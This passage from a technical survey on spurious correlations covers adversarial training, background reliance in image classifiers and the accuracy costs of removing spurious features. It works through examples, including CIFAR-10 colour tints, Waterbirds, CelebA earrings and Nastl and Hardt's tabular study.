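Texture, like shape, is often causal, so a network that relies more on shape does not necessarily rely more on causal features. A simpler reading is that adversarial training favours robust features, whether they are causal, like an animal's outline, or spurious, like a large lake. A network can then rely more on both the object's shape and the background.

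### A spurious cue that improves adversarial accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether a spurious feature can protect a network against attacks. They made CIFAR-10 images from five classes slightly redder and images from the other five slightly greener, with exceptions. In the strongest version, 95% of images had their class's colour. They trained ResNet-18s using standard training and attacked them on test images with the same colour correlation.

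The networks were more accurate when the correlation was stronger, and the benefit was up to four times larger under attack than on unaltered images. The colour shift added 0.25 to every value in one colour channel, or about 64 on the scale of 0 to 255, so an attacker limited to 8/255 could undo only an eighth of it. The tint also rules out half of the classes whenever the correlation holds. Changing the images' brightness instead of their colour gave a similar result.

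Backgrounds had this effect too. Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned the adversarially trained networks on either Mixed-Same or Mixed-Rand pictures, then tested them on pictures of the same kind, with and without attacks. Accuracy was higher on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds match the class, and in nearly all cases this advantage was larger under attack.

These results are hard to reconcile with the general claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious correlations. If it did, adding a spurious correlation should make a network easier to attack, and training against attacks should reduce its reliance on spurious features. The opposite happened in both cases. However, the protection depends on the correlation holding, because a network that relies on the tint will make more mistakes once the colours are swapped.

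Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features they test may differ from those other researchers blame for vulnerability. They test large, visible patterns, such as a tint or a lake, while the other researchers mean patterns too faint for people to see. Adversarial training could stop a network from relying on faint textures in the water while making it rely more on the lake, so both sides could be right about different features.

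Some evidence links ordinary attacks to backgrounds. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) applied a version of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment to Waterbirds, training networks on attacked images labelled with the attacker's target class. Networks trained on ordinary attacks focused heavily on the background, which suggests that the alterations carried information about it. Networks trained on plausible counterfactuals, which alter an image more realistically, focused on the bird, and their worst-group accuracy was 12% higher than with standard training. Attacks on a classifier that already relies on backgrounds may therefore exploit them, as Tang and colleagues found with coloured blocks.

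### When l-infinity attacks reduce reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a model in which plain training does use the spurious feature, so adversarial training can reduce this reliance as well as increase it. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and a noisy causal feature has an average of $y\mu_1$. A noisy spurious feature has an average of $y\mu_2$ in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples and $-y\mu_2$ in the rest. A larger $\mu$ makes a feature easier to classify by.

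Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change at every step. The researchers therefore fit one linear classifier to unaltered data, alter the data to fool that classifier, and fit a second one to the altered data. They compare the two on test data in which the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label.

When the spurious feature is easier to learn and the correlation is severe, both l2 and l-infinity attacks can make the second classifier less robust to the shift. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' finding about large spurious features. But l-infinity attacks can make that classifier more robust when the correlation is moderate, or when it is severe but the causal feature is easier to learn. The l2 attacks did not consistently improve robustness.

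Some simple arithmetic suggests why. An l-infinity attack moves both features by $\epsilon$ towards the wrong class. Over all the training examples, the average strength of the causal feature falls from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_1 - \epsilon$, while that of the spurious feature falls from $(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2$ to $(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, two cases come out differently:

| Training data | Causal and spurious strength before | After | Effect |
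|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_1 = 1$, $\mu_2 = 1$, $\zeta = 0.75$ | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.3 | Causal feature's lead grows from 2 times to 2.7 times |
| $\mu_1 = 1$, $\mu_2 = 2$, $\zeta = 0.95$ | 1.0 and 1.8 | 0.8 and 1.6 | Spurious feature's lead grows from 1.8 times to 2 times |

The weaker feature loses the larger share of its strength, so the attack increases whichever advantage was already there.

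Experiments on artificial data gave similar patterns, including with standard adversarial training that renews the attack at each step, but they used only linear classifiers with two features. The analysis might explain why l-infinity training had mixed effects on Moayeri and colleagues' networks. But nobody can yet measure how easy a bird is to learn compared with a pond in real photographs, so the analysis can't be used to predict whether l-infinity training will help on a particular collection of photographs.

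### Attacking a whole environment at once

Ordinary adversarial training chooses a separate alteration for each image, which may damage the bird as much as the water. Xin and colleagues instead use a single alteration $\delta_e$ for all the images in an environment $e$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_e \max_{\|\delta_e\| \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim e}\big[L(\theta, x + \delta_e, y)\big].$$

Pictures of animals on grass share a green background, but the animals differ in shape and position. An alteration that has to work for all the pictures should therefore mainly affect the grass, and the network should learn to rely on it less. These are the accuracies on shifted test images:

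| Training method | Coloured digits | NICO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| A separate alteration for each image | 57.9% | 70.5% |
| One alteration for the whole training set | 58.7% | 69.1% |
| One alteration for each environment | 68.4% | 72.6% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% |

The large gain on coloured digits should be treated with caution. The scores for plain training and IRM are those Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got when they used images from the test environment to choose settings. IRM's advantage disappeared without those images, and this method's could too. On NICO, the gain over plain training is well within the variation between runs. When Xin and colleagues trained on Mixed-Same pictures and tested on Mixed-Rand ones, accuracy rose only from 71.9% to 72.6%.

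The method is also a much weaker preparation for ordinary attacks, because a real attacker can tailor the alteration to each picture.

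## When does removing spurious features cost accuracy?

Removing the background can lower accuracy even when a method removes nothing else, because a background that matches the label in training often still matches it in new pictures and is therefore useful evidence. Some methods also discard part of the object, as in the over-adjustment that CaaM tries to prevent.

### A break-even point

Suppose landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, and the pictures are so blurry that a bird's shape points to the right label only 75% of the time. The background matches the label in 95% of the training pictures, and the two cues make errors independently. The background then favours its label by 19 to 1 and the shape by 3 to 1. When they disagree, the background wins by 19 to 3, so the best classifier for the training data always gives the answer that the background suggests. Its accuracy on new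 pictures equals the share of them in which background and label match:

| Backgrounds that match in the test set | Accuracy using both cues | Accuracy using shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Dropping the background improves average accuracy only when fewer than 75% of the test backgrounds match. If the share of matching backgrounds falls from 95% to 80%, the context has really shifted, but the classifier that uses the background is still 5 percentage points more accurate than the one that drops it.

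Removing the background feature, however, raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 75%. A classifier that relies on the background mislabels every landbird over water, so its accuracy on that group is 0% no matter how rare the group is. A classifier that uses only shape is 75% accurate on all four groups.

The break-even point also depends on how accurate the causal cue is. If sharper pictures made the shape indicate the correct class 97% of the time, the best classifier would follow the shape whenever the cues disagreed, and removing the background wouldn't change any of its answers.

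### When the training data leave gaps

In that example, the background helps because the shape is unreliable. Khani and Liang's *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can increase errors even when the causal features fully determine the label.

Khani and Liang's smallest example has two causal features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The number to predict is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. There is one training example, with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many combinations of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in linear models of this kind.

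Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2.$$

The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2, so the model with $s$ is more accurate whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. For a new example with $z_1 = z_2 = 1$, the right answer is 4. The model without $s$ predicts 2. The model with $s$ predicts 3 if $\alpha$ is 1, but only 1 if $\alpha$ is −1. The training example contains no information about $z_2$, so using $s$ amounts to guessing the weight on $z_2$, which can make predictions better or worse.

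The guess can help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang add a third causal feature, also with a correct weight of 2, and set $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. The model with $s$ now gets the weight on $z_2$ exactly right but gives $z_3$ a weight of −2. Removing $s$ therefore increases the error for groups that vary mostly in $z_2$ and reduces it for groups that vary mostly in $z_3$.

Khani and Liang prove that removing $s$ can increase error even when the data are balanced so that $s$ and $y$ are independent in both the training and the test sets. The effect of removing $s$ is determined by whether $s$ and $y$ depend on the unseen features in similar ways. But if an attacker can set $s$ to any value in its range, the model that uses $s$ always has the larger worst-case error.

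They also trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to recognise whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings:

| Group | Share of test images | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
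| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings input lowered accuracy by one point on average and by 10.9 points for people wearing both, but raised it by 25.8 points for the worst group. The network received this input separately from the photograph, so it could still detect earrings there without it. Removing the input is therefore a milder change than hiding the earrings themselves.

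Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. With hair colour as a further input, the network was 68.5% accurate when the earrings input for each photograph was set to whichever value gave the worse result. Without hair colour, its accuracy on this test fell to 66.7%.

Much of the loss in average accuracy is avoidable. Khani and Liang found that the accuracy gap between networks with and without the spurious input shrank as they added training data, in an experiment on pairs of handwritten digits. They also used the network with the earrings input to label 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then trained a network without that input on the newly labelled photographs. Its average accuracy reached 83.2%, and its worst-group accuracy stayed at 58.7%.

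### Lost information against transfer error

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) expresses this trade-off in one formula. The paper studies strategic classification, in which people change their own features to get a better decision, rather than image recognition. In its example, a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, while education is a spurious feature that predicts repayment only through a hidden cause, socioeconomic status.

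They measure error by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. After applicants have responded to the bank's classifier, its average error is

$$E_{\text{information}} + E_{\text{transfer}} + H.$$

$E_{\text{information}}$ is the error from not observing everything that affects repayment, $E_{\text{transfer}}$ is the error from relying on relationships that have changed since training, and $H$ is randomness that no classifier can remove. The best classifier that uses only causal features has no transfer error, and its information error is at most the entropy of the hidden cause, or 1 bit if that cause has two possible values. A classifier that also uses education has a smaller information error, but its transfer error has no upper limit.

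The same calculation for the blurry birds gives an average error of 0.81 bits at any location when the classifier uses shape alone. When it uses both cues, the average error is 0.25 bits if 95% of backgrounds match and 1.85 bits if 50% do. The break-even point by this measure is 79% instead of 75%, because the classifier using both cues is very confident when the background misleads it.

In simulations by Góis and colleagues, the best classifier used the spurious feature when applicants could change their features only a little. It relied on that feature less as applicants could change more, and used only the causal feature once they could change enough. Part of the reason doesn't apply to images, because an applicant who raises their income becomes more likely to repay, but editing a photograph of a landbird doesn't make the bird a waterbird. The guarantee also assumes that the hidden cause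 doesn't affect the causal features, which is doubtful when the hidden cause is socioeconomic status and the causal feature is income.

### Keeping some backgrounds in adversarial training

In photographs, how much the background helps a classifier varies between classes. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* reports a test of adversarially trained networks, which often rely more on backgrounds than standard ones do, using 50 pictures from each ImageNet class with the backgrounds removed. Many classes became harder to recognise, while others changed little or became easier. For example, snow helps identify a snowplow, but the surroundings of a sewing machine are mostly a distraction. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to cut-out objects looking unnatural.

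HICAT, the method in that paper, tries to remove only harmful background evidence. Like CAFE, it trains the network to respond to an attacked picture as it does to a helpfully altered one, which makes the network more confident of the right label. These helpful alterations tend to shift the network's attention to the background. An earlier method by the same team, DHAT, corrects for this by subtracting the class scores that the network gives to the background alone. HICAT subtracts a share of them that varies from picture to picture:

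$$z^* = z - w\,z_B, \qquad w = \frac{1-b}{2}.$$

Here $z$ contains the scores for the helpfully altered picture, $z_B$ contains the scores for its background, and $b$ ranges from −1 for a harmful background to 1 for a helpful or neutral one.

To find $b$, a separate classifier looks at the original picture and at a version with the object replaced by noise. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities it gives the correct label in the two cases. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

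$$b = \frac{p-p'}{|p-p'|}.$$

This score is almost always close to 1 or −1. If $p$ is 0.90, the score is 1 whether the background alone gives a probability of 0.05 or 0.85, even though the background is nearly useless in the first case and nearly sufficient in the second. The comparison shows whether the object adds evidence, not whether the background helps. A small network then learns to predict $b$ directly from the picture, and its predictions can fall between −1 and 1.

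HICAT nevertheless beat DHAT on all three datasets. These results are for WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer network, with l-infinity limits of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset | Unaltered images, DHAT and HICAT | AutoAttack, DHAT and HICAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.95%, 85.92% | 53.10%, 54.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.14%, 62.38% | 30.17%, 31.24% |
| ImageNet | 65.90%, 67.12% | 41.70%, 42.85% |

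An ablation on CIFAR-10 tested the effect of choosing what share of the background scores to subtract. On the wider network, subtracting half for every picture gave 52.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.73% when the share was chosen for each class and 54.56% when it was chosen for each picture. Using better object outlines from a segmentation model raised the 54.56% to 56.10%, about as large a gain as selection gave. On the smaller ResNet-18, selection added only about 0.6 points to either of HICAT's two training terms.

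The gains on unaltered images are consistent with the idea that some context is worth keeping. But backgrounds in these test sets correlate with the labels much as they do in training, the case shown in the top row of the break-even table. A test set in which that correlation changes could give the opposite result.

### Evidence from tabular data

The broadest test of whether causal features transfer better uses tables of personal data. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they chose features that almost certainly affect the outcome, plus a larger "arguably causal" set. For diabetes, for example, they classed education and former smoking as causal, and obesity as arguably causal because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. They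 trained 42,000 models and tested them on groups or places absent from training.

In all 16 tasks, models trained on every feature were the most accurate on both familiar and new data, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy on the new data than models trained only on causal features. Hospital mortality was the only task where the causal model had a smaller drop, and that model used 5 of the 7,491 features and just predicted the most common outcome. IRM and similar methods never did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them.

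Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that many of the chosen causal features were not stable. In predicting income, the link between place of birth and income changed a lot between states, while many non-causal features kept almost the same relationship with the outcome. In their simulation, the model using all features performed better than the one using only causal features when the non-causal relationships stayed the same, and worse when those relationships reversed.

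Hidden confounders could explain the unstable links. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of state economic policy, which may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions by standing in for the missing confounder. On new data, XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, had an average accuracy of 69.92% with causal features, 76.72% when arguably causal ones were added and 77.00% with all features. Leaving out the clearly non-causal features therefore lowered XGBoost's accuracy by only 0.28 points, and it slightly raised accuracy for three of the other four methods. Most of XGBoost's loss came from also leaving out features that may well be causes.

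Other researchers have replied by questioning the benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that plain training often wins because the test data contain no harmful change in the spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that averages can hide groups of examples where those correlations do harm. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) supports this with experiments on artificial correlations, in which methods designed for shifts beat plain training significantly only when the correlation was extreme and then reversed.

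Nastl and Hardt's result applies only loosely to photographs. A duck's bill doesn't cause the duck, so by their definition it is more like a symptom of a disease than a cause. In the five tasks that included features caused by the outcome, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new data. Nastl and Hardt name two image collections where causal methods may do better, one of wild animals and one with artificial spurious correlations.

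### Deciding whether to keep the context

Whether to remove background features depends on how often background and label will match where the classifier is used. A hundred labelled pictures from the new location are enough to estimate a rate near 75% to within about 8 points. That is precise enough to recognise a rate of 95% or 50%, but not to choose reliably when the rate is near the break-even point.

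Context is worth keeping when the object is hard to make out or the training set is too small to cover the object's variety, provided the correlation between object and context will probably hold. Removing it is better when mistakes on rare combinations of object and context would be serious, even if keeping it would raise average accuracy.

When images may be attacked, whether removing spurious features costs accuracy depends on what the attacker can alter. Moayeri and colleagues found that context can stay useful against small pixel changes, which can't replace a whole background. But an attacker who can choose where to take the photograph can change the whole background.

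A network that keeps C and S apart doesn't have to discard S. If $q$ is the share of backgrounds that match at the new location, the best weight for the background in the blurry-bird example is

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

compared with $\ln 3$, or 1.10, for the shape. The background's weight is 1.39 when 80% of backgrounds match, so it decides the answer when the cues disagree. At 60% the weight is 0.41 and the shape decides, and at 50% it is zero.
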